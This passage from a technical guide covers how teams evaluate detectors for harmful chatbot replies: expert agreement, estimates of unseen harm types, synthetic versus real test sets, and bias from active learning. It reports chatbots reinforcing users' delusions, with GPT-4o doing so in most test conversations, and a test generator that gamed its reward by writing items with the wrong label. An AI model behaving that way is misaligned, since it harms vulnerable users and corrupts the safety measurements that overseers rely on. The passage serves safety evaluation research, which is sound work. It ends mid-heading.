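In the other rows, the clinicians compared an updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o, while the figures for real traffic and the hard test sets compare it with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. For real traffic, OpenAI reports only the relative change, so a 65% fall could mean a drop from 20% of replies to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%.

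Each hard test set contains more than 1,000 conversations that OpenAI selected because they were likely to draw bad replies. OpenAI warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic." OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) adds that the company built the sets around cases its existing models were not handling well. The results therefore don't show that the August model responded badly to 73% of users with signs of psychosis. The selection may also exaggerate the improvement. On the psychosis set, undesired replies fell from 73% to 8%, an 89% drop, compared with 65% in real traffic. If the August model's own failures helped decide which cases were included, the comparison was biased against it, as it was against the first detector in the example above.

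OpenAI's later publications mostly extend the testing to longer and more varied conversations. In February, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced evaluations that simulate extended conversations. In May, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported results on difficult cases where the danger becomes clear only gradually. In long single conversations, safe replies improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, the gains were 39% and 52%. The post doesn't give the rates before or after, so these percentages don't show how often the model still fails. In September, *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presented an open benchmark that the company developed with more than 80 licensed experts. The publication says that most earlier evaluations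 focused on emergencies, leaving a gap in knowledge about other mental health conversations.

In August 2026, Transluce, an AI research group, published tests of 77 model variants on 157 simulated users. It used anonymized information from OpenAI and Anthropic about real use to make the simulations more realistic. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o and two other older models. Transluce designed many of the simulated users as difficult edge cases, so these percentages don't show how often this happens in daily use.

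### When experts disagree

The clinicians in OpenAI's study agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. Their disagreement limits how well any detector can score against their labels.

A simple model gives a rough idea of the limit. Suppose every reply has a true label, and each expert departs from it with probability $e$, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

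$$a = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

Agreement of 71% to 77% then means that each expert is wrong on about 13% to 18% of replies. A perfect detector would match a single expert's labels only 82% to 87% of the time, so a detector that scored 95% against one expert would probably be copying that expert's mistakes. A perfect detector would match the majority verdict of three experts 92% to 95% of the time.

Percent agreement can also look better than it is, since some agreement happens by chance. If two people each flag 1% of items at random, they agree on 98% of them. Cohen's kappa, a relative of the measure that Moore and colleagues used, corrects for this:

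$$\kappa = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

where $c$ is the agreement expected by chance. With 74% agreement, kappa is 0.48 if the experts call half the replies undesirable, but only 0.19 if they call 80% of them undesirable. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a language model's verdicts on harmful counseling replies matched experts' verdicts 78% to 87% of the time, which the paper describes as strong alignment. Kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. Those figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement of roughly 64% to 80%.

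Agreement also varies with the concept. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support replies on three qualities. Their kappa was 0.80 for soothing and 0.69 for reframing, but 0.40 for endorsing, with an interval of 0.04 to 0.64. Language models agreed with the average of the two experts at 0.63 or better on all three. As the paper notes, this does not show that the models beat the experts, because averaging removes some of each expert's quirks and makes the average easier to match.

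All this assumes that experts make independent mistakes about a shared truth, but Jafari and colleagues found that experts disagreed in consistent ways. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between responses. It was between 0.09 and 0.30 on their eight rating scales, and they treat anything below 0.40 as poor. Some of this may be due to the material, because the measure falls when the responses are all of similar quality. But the experts also applied different standards. On the scale for whether the chatbot was open about its limits, one psychiatrist gave high marks only if it explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, while another was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Of the 170 responses that the second psychiatrist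 rated 4 out of 5, the first rated 163 a 2.

Disagreement was highest on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts and lowest on ADHD, although the gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD was only 0.14 points on the five-point scale.

Adding more experts won't settle a difference like this, because a majority vote only records which view had more supporters. Jafari and colleagues recommend preserving the disagreement instead of averaging it away. But a detector still has to give a verdict, so the policy owner has to decide whether a reminder is required and record the decision. Clearer criteria may help. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports substantial agreement between people rating replies to users with symptoms of psychosis, using criteria written with psychologists and psychiatrists. However, the paper lists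 using domain experts as raters as a future improvement. The agreement suggests that people can apply the criteria consistently, but it doesn't show whether experts would accept the resulting labels.

A team can report the detector's accuracy against each expert's labels separately, and on the items where all the experts agreed. Dropping the contested items without saying so would make the test easier and the detector look better.

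### Does the set cover the harm?

A detector may do well on every type in the seed set and still miss types that nobody included. To estimate this risk, the team can hold out one type at a time, developing the detector without any examples of that type and then testing it on them. A random split is less demanding because the developers will have seen examples of every type in the test.

Balashankar, Ma and colleagues at Google (2023) used this design in *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, when detectors still usually needed training for each rule. They tested how well a detector could adapt to a new rule from five examples, which they drew at random because in practice the first examples are whatever users or red-teamers happen to find. They used one dataset of moral judgments and one of toxic comments, each with five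 rules, and treated each rule in turn as new.

On the moral judgments, a model trained on the other four rules had an F1 of 17% to 31% on the new one, compared with 53% for a model trained on all five rules. The usual ways of learning from five examples added little. The best method trained on the five new examples plus the 100 most similar examples from the old rules, which raised F1 to 36% to 38%. Adding 100 random old examples made almost no difference. On the toxic comments, the same method raised AUC from 0.69–0.78 to 0.86–0.92. AUC is the chance that the detector ranks a random positive above a random negative.

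The choice of examples mattered a lot. With a simpler training method, F1 on the rule about harm averaged 32% with five random examples, but only 9% with the five most similar to the old rules. Balashankar and colleagues could measure this only because their "new" rules were existing ones with large labeled test sets. They also acknowledge that the rules overlapped, with a correlation of 0.68 between the labels "toxic" and "obscene".

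More recently, *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) removed four randomly chosen risk topics from a detector's training data. The detector did about as well on three of them as it did with full training, but not on the fourth. This is encouraging, but a team can't tell in advance which result its new harm will resemble. For a detector that reads a policy, holding out a type of harm means not looking at examples of it while writing the prompt and setting the threshold.

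Holding out types only works for types that someone has listed, and lists tend to be incomplete. Transluce identified half of the 14 chatbot behaviors in its evaluation while the work was under way. One of these was helping with creative writing that may be about the user's own suicide.

The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, addresses the types that are not on the list. If $N$ cases have been drawn at random and $f_1$ types have appeared exactly once, then

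$$\text{chance that the next case is of an unseen type} \approx \frac{f_1}{N}$$

Suppose a team has confirmed 40 positives from a random sample of traffic. Five types account for 14, 9, 6, 5 and 2 of them, and four other types appear once each. The estimated share of positives that belong to unseen types is 4/40, or 10%. The estimate treats each case in turn as if it were the last one found, and counts how many would have been a type not seen among the other 39. Only the four types that appear once meet that condition. With 1,000 positives a day, as in the running example, about 100 conversations a day would belong to types the team has never seen.

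The estimate is rough for small samples. On average it is too high by at most $1/N$, here 2.5 percentage points, but a single sample can be much further off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that, with probability $1-\gamma$, the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{N} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{N}}$$

For 40 cases and 95% confidence, this comes to 83 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. Reducing it to 5 points would take more than 10,000 cases. The formula covers the worst possible distribution of types, so the real error is usually smaller. Even so, a second sample of 40 might easily have two singletons or six.

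The estimate requires randomly drawn examples, so it can't be used on examples that experts wrote to a plan. If they wrote one example for each of 30 types, the formula would give a 100% chance that the next example is of a new type, and if they wrote four for each of ten types, it would give 0%. For user complaints, it estimates the chance that the next complaint is of a new type, which may be quite different from the chance in traffic. The estimate also depends on how finely the team divides the types. Treating spying neighbors and spying relatives as separate types would create more singletons and raise the estimate.

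A team that recalculates the estimate after every batch and stops when it looks low enough will sometimes stop because of a lucky streak. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper limit on the rate of unseen failures that stays valid however often the tester checks it. The method works like a series of bets that this rate is below some threshold. Each session without a new kind of failure increases the stake, each new kind reduces it, and a large enough stake counts as evidence that the rate is below the threshold. The method can also correct for testing on a different mix of tasks from real use, but only if the tester knows how the two mixes differ, and nobody knows how examples that experts made up differ from real use.

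Li and colleagues tried the method on records of AI coding sessions, where failures were fairly common and were sorted into 538 categories. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to show that fewer than 10% of future sessions would contain a new kind of failure. If delusion encouragement has a prevalence of 0.1%, we already know before testing that its unseen types make up at most 0.1% of conversations, so a limit on their share of all conversations is of little use. Their share of the positives is more useful, and estimating it requires a random sample of positives large enough to show which types recur.

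## Can synthetic examples stand in for real ones?

A synthetic example is a test item that a language model writes to fit a specification. A team with 20 real positives can generate 2,000 synthetic ones within a day. If its detector catches 95% of them, the confidence interval is only about plus or minus one percentage point. But that interval applies only to the kind of conversations the generator writes, and recall on real users' conversations could be far lower, or higher.

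### From a policy to a test set

A language model that gets the same request a thousand times will write many near-copies. The survey *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu, 2025) reports that the results are more varied when the model first lists topics and then writes an example for each. A team can do something similar by turning its policy into a grid of attributes. For encouragement of delusions, these might be the type of violation, the tone, the length of the conversation, the language, and the context, such as whether the user has mentioned a diagnosis. Eight types, three tones, three lengths, four languages and three contexts make 864 combinations. The team doesn't have to write examples for all of them, because a few dozen well-chosen combinations can cover every pair of values from different attributes. That gives the set a chance of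 exposing a detector that fails only on long conversations in Spanish.

The model then writes items for each chosen cell. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Apple did this, starting from examples by red-teamers. A model listed variations on each harmful concept, put them into sentences a user might plausibly write, then varied the style and tone.

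Splitting up the job like this seems to help a lot. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to rebuild two human-written reading-comprehension benchmarks. One of them, CondaQA, tests whether a reader understands what a negated statement implies. When the model was given the instructions meant for human writers, at most a quarter of its CondaQA questions were valid. Using smaller steps, several candidates per passage and automatic filters raised this to 73%.

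Some of the items should be matched pairs, which differ only in the fact that decides the label. Suppose the policy exempts collaborative fiction. In one version, the user wants help with a novel whose narrator believes the neighbors have bugged the house. In the other, the user believes this about their own neighbors. The chatbot's encouraging reply is the same in both, but only the second version is a violation. The detector gets credit for a pair only if it is right about both versions, so one that flags every mention of a bugged house scores zero on the pairs despite catching all the positives. Pairs can be much harder than single items. On the human-written CondaQA, GPT-4o answered 70% of the original questions correctly, but it was right on all four versions of a passage only 37% of the time. (The counterfactual policy test does the reverse, keeping the item fixed and changing the policy.)

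Getting a model to change one fact and nothing else is hard. To change what a CondaQA passage negated, Gill and colleagues had the model identify what the original negated, write a question with that as the answer, and then edit the passage so that the answer changed. *CG-Probes* (Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues, 2026) added a useful control when testing detectors of urgent messages from cancer patients. Besides pairs of messages that differed in urgency, it included paraphrases that kept the urgency the same. One detector computed a risk score directly from a numerical representation of the text. A change in medical urgency moved its score 3.7 times as much as a paraphrase did, which is reasonable evidence that the detector was responding to more than wording.

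The team then removes duplicates, including items that reword a seed example or an item from a public benchmark. Gill and colleagues checked 50 of the questions they generated for DROP, the second benchmark, and found that nine were paraphrases of questions already in it.

Finally, experts label a random part of the set without seeing the intended labels. This part has to be reasonably large. In Gill and colleagues' last small check, all 16 DROP questions were valid, but in a larger sample 89% were. They had kept revising the prompt until the small check came out well, which made some drop likely. If experts find 5 wrong labels among 50 items, the true error rate could be anywhere from 4% to 21%, and the errors in the unchecked items remain. For a test set of a few hundred items, it is better to have experts label everything.

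Real negatives are plentiful, so the team doesn't need synthetic ones to estimate the false positive rate in ordinary traffic. Synthetic negatives are useful for testing particular exemptions, such as the one for fiction.

### Training data is a separate matter

Synthetic examples can also train a detector, but working well for training doesn't show that they are good test items, because every bad test item directly affects the score, while one bad item among thousands has little effect on training.

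In the best-known early study of synthetic training data, *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write examples for ten tasks, trained classifiers on them, and tested the classifiers on real text. On the four most objective tasks, such as spotting spam, F1 was 3 to 6 points lower than for the same classifier trained on real data. On the six most subjective, which included detecting humor and sarcasm, it was 27 points lower on average. GPT-3.5 is obsolete, so the size of the gap is mostly of historical interest. The likely explanation is that the synthetic text was less varied than the real text, especially on the subjective tasks. This still matters because deciding whether a chatbot has encouraged a delusion is also quite subjective. Using several generators may help. In *Text Classification in the LLM Era*,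 Vajjala and Shimangaud (2025) got better classifiers by combining training data from three models than by using data from any one of them, although the combined set was also three times as large.

A team that trains and tests on synthetic data should use different generators and different topics for the two sets. Otherwise the detector can learn patterns specific to the generator's text in training and detect the same patterns in the test. Řeháček and colleagues used Gemini to write training examples and GPT-5.4 to write test examples, with no topics shared between the sets. In a stricter design, *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) trained small detectors for a bank's chatbots partly on synthetic violations but tested them only on real queries that people had labeled.

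### Are synthetic items easier?

Gill and colleagues found that generated questions were usually easier for models than human-written ones. On CondaQA, GPT-4o scored 70% on the human-written questions and 84% on the generated ones. Four of the five models they tested did better on the generated version by most measures, with Llama 3.3 the exception. Yet researchers in the field who compared how well the two kinds of question followed the guidelines often preferred the generated ones. Experts who check only whether each item fits the specification would therefore not notice that the test had become easier.

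GPT-4o scored 62 on the human-written DROP questions and 85 on the generated ones, but most of that gap may come from the choice of human-written sample, which was unusually hard. On 1,000 other questions from the same benchmark, GPT-4o scored 83.

Mathematics teaching offers a cleaner comparison. For *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 real exam answers from high-school students and had language models of varying ability play students and write another 224 to the same problems. Experts graded both sets in the same way to establish the correct scores. Four language models then graded the answers, and all were more accurate on the synthetic ones. Gemini 3 Pro was off by two points or more on 13% of the synthetic answers and 29% of the real ones. A second human grader checked 50 of the real answers and never differed from the first by two points or more, so ambiguous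 grading can't explain the difference. Changing the surface style didn't close the gap either. The students' mistakes were much more varied than the synthetic ones, which fell into a few predictable patterns.

For safety detectors, the most direct evidence is from Řeháček and colleagues' cancer study. Two oncologists graded 90 real and 110 synthetic queries, and the researchers measured each detector's agreement with the oncologists using a version of kappa that penalizes large errors more heavily. Two openly downloadable language models, one of them gpt-oss-safeguard, scored at least 0.94 on the synthetic queries and between 0.64 and 0.89 on the real ones. But the two sets also differed in severity, because the synthetic queries were added to fill the high-risk grades, for which real examples were scarce. In the larger pool from which the 200 came, 97% of the queries expressing suicidal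 intent were synthetic. The models may have scored higher on the synthetic queries because extreme cases are easier to grade.

gpt-oss-safeguard still missed some real emergencies. Of 28 queries that GPT-5.4 had labeled as clear medical emergencies, it rated 8 as needing no action. The detector that computes a score missed none of these emergencies, but it flagged 19.5% of harmless queries, while gpt-oss-safeguard flagged none of those.

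Synthetic items can also be harder than real ones. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, generated abusive Reddit comments by combining an invented user profile with a particular kind of abuse. Four detectors averaged 31% accuracy on these comments and 63% on the human-written collection that had supplied the kinds of abuse. Some of the comments counted as misses may not have been abusive. In a related set of trolling comments, a majority of five human judges labeled 96% of a sample correctly, but half of that sample came from agents told to be helpful, which made the task easy.

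*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) reports no significant differences in how language models behaved on 184 harmful posts from the forum 4chan and on rewritten versions of them. But the rewrites preserved what a real person chose to say, and the researchers kept only those that a moderation tool still flagged. The result may not apply to conversations that a model invents from a policy, since these aren't based on anything a real person wrote.

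Because the error can go in either direction, a team can't correct a synthetic score by subtracting some standard amount.

### NodeSyn: do more failures mean a more realistic test?

Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NodeSyn*, present a more elaborate pipeline, developed at Google. It breaks a policy into three levels of topics, searches published documents for the groups of people each topic affects, and writes queries from the combination. The researchers sent these queries to four unnamed chatbots, along with human-written queries and generic synthetic ones that a model had written from a definition of self-harm. An automated rater then judged the replies. The table shows the share it considered harmful or risky on the topic of self-harm:

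| Chatbot | Human-written | Generic synthetic | NodeSyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15.9% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| B | 8.9% | 2.0% | 15.9% |
| C | 1.9% | 2.3% | 9.9% |
| D | 4.8% | 2.0% | 14.6% |

The structured queries clearly drew more replies that the rater considered bad, which makes them useful for finding weaknesses but not more realistic. Rashid and colleagues didn't compare them with real chatbot traffic. For the human-written set, they cite a paper on detecting suicidal thoughts in social media forums, where people write differently than they do to a chatbot.

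Some of the replies counted as failures may have been acceptable. The rater could mark a reply as risky for discussing self-harm without offering sources of help, but many NodeSyn queries are written from the viewpoint of researchers or health professionals. A researcher who asks how clinicians grade the severity of injuries probably needs a factual answer, not a crisis line. Human reviewers also checked 700 of the rater's judgments on self-harm and medical advice and found errors in 60 (8.6%). That error rate is almost as high as chatbot C's failure rate.

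The same problem affects the detector results. One detector classified 56% of the NodeSyn self-harm queries as safe, compared with 14% of the human-written ones. Rashid and colleagues count these as queries that got past the detector, but "safe" is the correct verdict if, for example, a nurse is asking how to support a patient. Experts would have to label each query under the detector's own policy to find out how many of the 56% were real misses.

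### Where the errors come from

The most basic error is a wrong label. For example, a generator asked to write a violation may write something that the policy exempts. If this happens with 20 of 200 intended positives, a detector that applies the policy perfectly will have a measured recall of 90%, while one that flags everything will score 100%. Asking for difficult items makes this worse. Ilin and colleagues rewarded a generator for writing items that their detector got wrong, and it soon learned to produce unsafe text when the label was supposed to be safe, and the reverse, so the detector was marked wrong on those items for giving the correct answer.

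Low variety is harder to see, because each item may look fine by itself. The generated CondaQA questions averaged 18 words and the human-written ones 27. Low variety also makes the confidence interval too narrow. If a model generates 2,000 conversations from 20 seed examples, and results for conversations from the same seed have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is about 50, so the set gives only as much information as about 40 independent conversations.

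Generated text may also have a recognizable style. If all the positives are synthetic and all the negatives are real, a detector trained or tuned on that mixture can do well by learning to recognize machine-written text. Training a simple model to predict the label from features that shouldn't matter can reveal such shortcuts. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect invented citations, includes such a test using title length, number of authors and year. The simple model was 4.6 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common label, just under the 5 points that the paper treats as a warning sign.

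The generator may also miss the same kinds of violation as the detector, particularly if both are language models with similar training. It won't write kinds of violation that it doesn't recognize. Automatic filtering can add to the problem. Suppose a generator writes 100 blatant positives and 100 subtle ones, and the detector catches 98 of the blatant and 50 of the subtle, a recall of 74%. The team then keeps only the items that a second model confirms as violations. If the second model makes the same mistakes as the detector, it discards the 52 items that the detector misses, and measured recall rises to 100%. If its mistakes are equally common but independent of the detector's, recall still rises to about 82%, because most of the items it discards are subtle. Řeháček and colleagues used a filter like this, keeping synthetic test queries only when a smaller version of GPT-5.4 confirmed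 the intended grade. This may partly explain why language models did so well on those queries.

### Checking the set against reality

One check is to train a classifier to tell real items from synthetic ones. If it does no better than chance (an AUC of 0.5) on items it hasn't seen, it has found no difference. The classifier has to compare real harmful items with synthetic harmful ones, because otherwise it could separate the two sets by harmfulness alone. In Lakara and colleagues' pipeline, a language model was asked to spot the synthetic items, but all of those were harmful and all the real ones were harmless. Once the pipeline could revise the model's instructions, the model drifted into judging whether items were harmful.

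With few real positives, this check is weak. Even if there were no difference between 20 real and 200 synthetic positives, a classifier's AUC would often land anywhere between 0.37 and 0.63 by chance. *HALLMARK* reports that, for six of nine types of invented citation, statistical tests found no difference between real and synthetic examples on the three simple features. But there were only about 5 to 20 real examples per type, and the paper says this result isn't evidence that the two are equivalent. A high AUC may reflect a harmless difference, such as tidier punctuation, so the team should look at which features the classifier relies on.

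Another check is whether the synthetic and real sets rank several detectors in the same order. If they do, the synthetic set may be good enough for choosing between detectors, even if its scores are too high or too low. The evidence is mixed. Lee and colleagues' synthetic abusive comments ranked four detectors in the same order as the human-written ones, which would happen by chance only one time in 24. Their synthetic trolling comments swapped the bottom two and shrank the leader's advantage from about 18 points to under 2. In Mao and colleagues' study, the best two graders changed places. On CondaQA, GPT-4o had the lowest accuracy of five models on the human-written questions and the highest on the generated ones, though with only 59 generated questions, some of that could be luck. In the cancer study, gpt-oss-safeguard and the score-based detector were practically tied on medical urgency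 on real queries, at 0.64 and 0.65. On synthetic queries, the score-based detector stayed at 0.63 while the language models reached at least 0.94, so a team relying on those queries would have thought gpt-oss-safeguard was far better.

For a new harm, the team usually has too few real positives to rank detectors reliably. It can run the same pipeline on an older category with plenty of real cases, such as encouragement of self-harm. Gill and colleagues did essentially this when they rebuilt existing benchmarks. If the pipeline gives misleading results there, the team has little reason to trust it on delusions. Good results are encouraging, but the new harm may still be different.

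### A worked example: 95% on synthetic cases, 14 of 20 on real ones

Suppose a detector catches 190 of 200 synthetic positives (95%) and 14 of 20 real ones (70%). Experts confirmed all the labels, and nobody used any of these items to develop the detector.

If recall on cases like the real ones were also 95%, the detector would catch 14 or fewer out of 20 only about once in 3,000 tries. So the team can conclude that the synthetic set overstates recall on this kind of case, but not precisely by how much. The Wilson interval for recall on the real cases is 48% to 85%, and a 95% interval for the gap between the two recalls is about 9 to 47 percentage points. Both intervals assume the cases are independent.

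The real cases might be subtler on average. The team can check this by comparing them with synthetic cases that are equally subtle. Suppose half of the synthetic positives are subtle, and the detector catches 90% of those and all of the blatant ones. Even if all 20 real cases were subtle, it should have caught about 18, and the chance of it catching 14 or fewer would be about 1%. The synthetic subtle cases are therefore probably easier to detect than the real subtle ones.

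Pooling the results would hide the gap between synthetic and real scores. The combined score is 204 out of 220, or 93%, but it comes almost entirely from synthetic conversations. The team also shouldn't multiply other synthetic scores by 70/95 to estimate real ones, because the gap may be quite different for another type of violation or another detector.

The 70% estimates recall in daily traffic only if the 20 cases were a random sample of the positives in that traffic. The team should still report 14 of 20 as its main result, with the interval and the source of the cases, and give the synthetic result separately.

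The six missed conversations are worth reading closely. Perhaps in four of them the chatbot never states the delusion but helps the user make plans based on it, for instance by suggesting where to look for hidden microphones. The team can generate new matched pairs of this type and use them to improve the detector's instructions. It then needs fresh real cases to measure recall, because it has used these six for development.

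If the detector had caught 19 of the 20 real cases, its measured recall would have been 95% on both the real and the synthetic cases. But the interval for 19 of 20 runs from 76% to 99%, so its true recall on real cases could still have been almost 20 points lower than on synthetic ones.

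## How does active learning find real positives, and what does it do to measurement?

Real positives make better test cases than synthetic ones, but a random sample of traffic contains very few of them. Active learning uses a model to choose which conversations people label next. This can find far more positives for the same effort, but the resulting labels give a biased estimate of the detector's accuracy.

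### The loop and its selection rules

The team starts with its seed examples, adds some ordinary conversations as negatives, and trains a model to score conversations. The model scores a large pool of unlabeled traffic, a selection rule picks a batch of perhaps 100 conversations, and experts label it. The team then retrains the model on everything labeled so far and repeats this until the labeling budget runs out. A small classifier that works on embeddings (numerical representations of the text) can do the scoring instead of the detector under test, and it takes little compute to retrain after every batch.

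The simplest selection rule picks the conversations with the highest scores. Uncertainty sampling picks those with the least certain predictions, which for a yes-or-no label means scores closest to 0.5. A similarity rule considers only conversations whose embeddings are close to those of labeled items, such as the seeds. Variety rules spread the batch out, for example by repeatedly taking the conversation farthest from anything labeled so far. Disagreement rules use several models, or several randomly altered copies of one model, and pick the conversations on which their outputs differ. Stamatis and colleagues used a similar rule to look for cases that the product's safety classifier had missed.

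### Starting with fewer than ten positives

Uncertainty sampling is a poor first choice. Five positives give a model little basis for placing the 0.5 score, and when 999 of every 1,000 conversations are negatives, most of those scored near 0.5 will be negatives too. Researchers call this the cold-start problem.

Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, argue that the rule for choosing which items to label with a small budget should be the opposite of the rule with a large one. Their mathematical model divides the items into an easy region and a hard region, which are learned separately. With few labels, adding more in the easy region reduces the total error fastest. Once error there is low, labels help more in the hard region, where uncertainty sampling tends to select items. For small budgets, they propose grouping the pool into clusters and labeling the most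 typical item in each. This worked very well on photographs in ten equally common classes, but it is unlikely to find a rare harm, because the most typical conversation in almost any cluster will be harmless.

Selection rules that favor likely positives find more of them. *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* (Coleman, Chou and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 450 image categories with prevalences of 0.11% to 0.20%, starting with 5 positives and 95 negatives for each. After 2,000 labels per category, picking the highest-scoring images had found 74% of the positives in the pool, and uncertainty sampling had found 57%. A random sample of that size would contain about two to four positives. Searching only the 100 nearest neighbors of each labeled image worked almost as well, and the model had to score only about 6% of the pool. In a second image collection,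 the neighbor search did much better on concepts whose examples cluster together, such as "monster truck", than on scattered ones, such as "electric blue". Encouragement of delusions may be more like the scattered concepts, because delusions about neighbors, religion and medicine share little vocabulary.

The highest-score rule keeps finding near-copies of what the team already has, which is probably why it performed poorly when Coleman and colleagues searched 10 billion images. In *Positive-First Most Ambiguous*, Zaher, Buisson and Joly (2026) propose a compromise that takes items scored just above 0.5 first, then higher-scoring ones, and goes below 0.5 only if the batch isn't full. They started from one positive and five negatives and labeled ten images per round. On two of three image collections, more than 80% of the images this rule chose were positives. To measure variety, they divided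 each category into 32 clusters and counted the clusters in which the search had found at least one positive. After 25 rounds on one collection, the compromise had reached 95% of the clusters, uncertainty sampling 90% and the highest-score rule 88%. So uncertainty sampling can recover from a bad start, at least on images with good embeddings, although most of the images it selected for labeling were irrelevant.

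A team with fewer than ten positives could therefore begin by labeling the conversations most similar to each seed and those the detector scores highest, removing near-duplicates and limiting how many come from one user. Once it has a few dozen varied positives, it can add cases where the detector's score is uncertain. A detector that takes the policy as input can also supply scores before any labels exist.

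### OpenAI's 2022 moderation pipeline

OpenAI described an early industrial use of this approach in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). Its detector was the older kind, trained on labels. Some of its categories were very rare, with self-harm appearing in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful content involving threats in 0.017%.

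For categories with no suitable public data, such as self-harm, Markov and colleagues had GPT-3 write the first examples from templates. The templates varied details such as the narrator, the type of text and a word that had to appear. The first detector then scored a large random sample of production traffic, and three methods selected items to label in parallel. One chose items at random, one chose randomly among items scoring above a threshold, and one chose items with scores closest to 0.5. Some subcategories still had very few positives after several rounds, so the team had GPT-3 write more, using the real ones as examples.

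To measure the benefit, they started from 6,000 labeled public examples and ran three rounds. In each, the current model scored 500,000 production samples, and people labeled about 2,000 of them. They did the same with purely random selection for comparison:

| Category | Random selection | Active learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any undesired content | 3.4% | about 40% | about 12 |
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17 |
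| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 |
| Hate with threats or calls for violence | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 |

Over about 6,000 labels, the self-harm figures correspond to roughly 110 positives instead of 5. Even with active learning, though, more than 98% of the labels went to items that weren't about self-harm.

Markov and colleagues also report that the detector's performance on rare categories improved by up to ten times, measured on a separate set of about 5,500 production samples. If those were a random sample, only two to five would have involved self-harm, so the result for that category would be very uncertain.

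### Getting by with a few hundred labels

In 2025 Google reported much larger reductions in training data for classifiers that detect unsafe ads. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) summarizes the method. A language model given few or no examples labels a large pool, and a clustering step finds places where items the model labeled positive overlap with items it labeled negative. Experts label only these confusing cases, the developers retrain the model on them, and the cycle repeats.

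The experiments replaced about 100,000 labels from crowd workers with 250 to 450 from experts, collected over five or six rounds. This cut the number of labels by a factor of a few hundred; the 10,000-fold reduction in the title is the maximum for production systems. On a model with 3.25 billion parameters, agreement with experts rose by 55–65% in relative terms, which doesn't by itself show how good the classifier became. The new examples were both better chosen and labeled by experts, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

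A later method, described in *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), multiplies the probabilities from a large pretrained model and a small trained one. Where the combined prediction is confident, the method accepts the large model's label without a human check. People then label items chosen from the rest. The paper reports that this method needs less than half as many labels as the best existing one.

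The clearest gains were on images, where the large model was often already accurate. On one version of CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, the large model alone had an accuracy of 85%, averaged over classes. After people had labeled 10% of the pool, the new method reached 86%, and the best older rule reached 78%. On two text collections, the large model alone scored only 41% and 26%, and the new method did slightly worse than the best older rules (91% against 93%, and 82% against 86%). A team working on a new harm doesn't yet know how accurate the large model will be on it. If the model confidently misses one type of violation, this method would add those conversations to the training data as negatives without anyone checking them.

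A rule that finds positives well does not always select good training examples. Zhang and colleagues also found that classifiers were often worse when trained on examples chosen by the highest-score rule than on examples chosen at random. On one text collection with 10% of the pool labeled, accuracy was 63% with the highest-score rule and 87% with random selection. But in Coleman and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, the highest-score rule produced classifiers as good as those from uncertainty sampling.

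### Why the collected labels are not a test set

Suppose a team labels 400 of the day's million conversations from the running example. If it picks the 400 with the highest scores, half might be positives. The table compares this with two other ways of choosing 400, using illustrative numbers for the rule that picks scores nearest the threshold:

| How the 400 were chosen | Positives | Recall on them | False positive rate on them |
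|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 200 | 100% | 100% |
| Scores nearest the threshold | 40 | 60% | 49% |
| At random | usually 0 or 1 | not measurable | about 0.4% |
| All traffic, for comparison | 1,000 | 80% | 0.42% |

Every row uses the same detector. The top 400 items all score above the threshold, so the detector flags all of them, and recall and the false positive rate are both 100% by construction. Near the threshold, roughly half the items fall on each side, so both rates are closer to 50%. The shares of positives, 50% and 10%, are equally uninformative because both are far above the real prevalence of 0.1%.

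If the detector is retrained on these labels, its measured performance on them will probably be too high, because a model usually does better on items it was trained on. The labels can also bias comparisons between detectors. If detector A chose the items it scored highest, the set contains few positives that A scores low, so the comparison understates the advantage of a detector B that catches them.

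*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) shows mathematically that the average error on actively chosen items generally differs from the average error on the pool until the team has labeled nearly all of it. In the paper's experiments on handwritten digits, the average error on the chosen items was too high because the selection rule favored hard ones. The paper also reviews 15 of the most-cited papers on active learning for images with neural networks. Only two mentioned the problem, and neither corrected for it.

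### The blind spot

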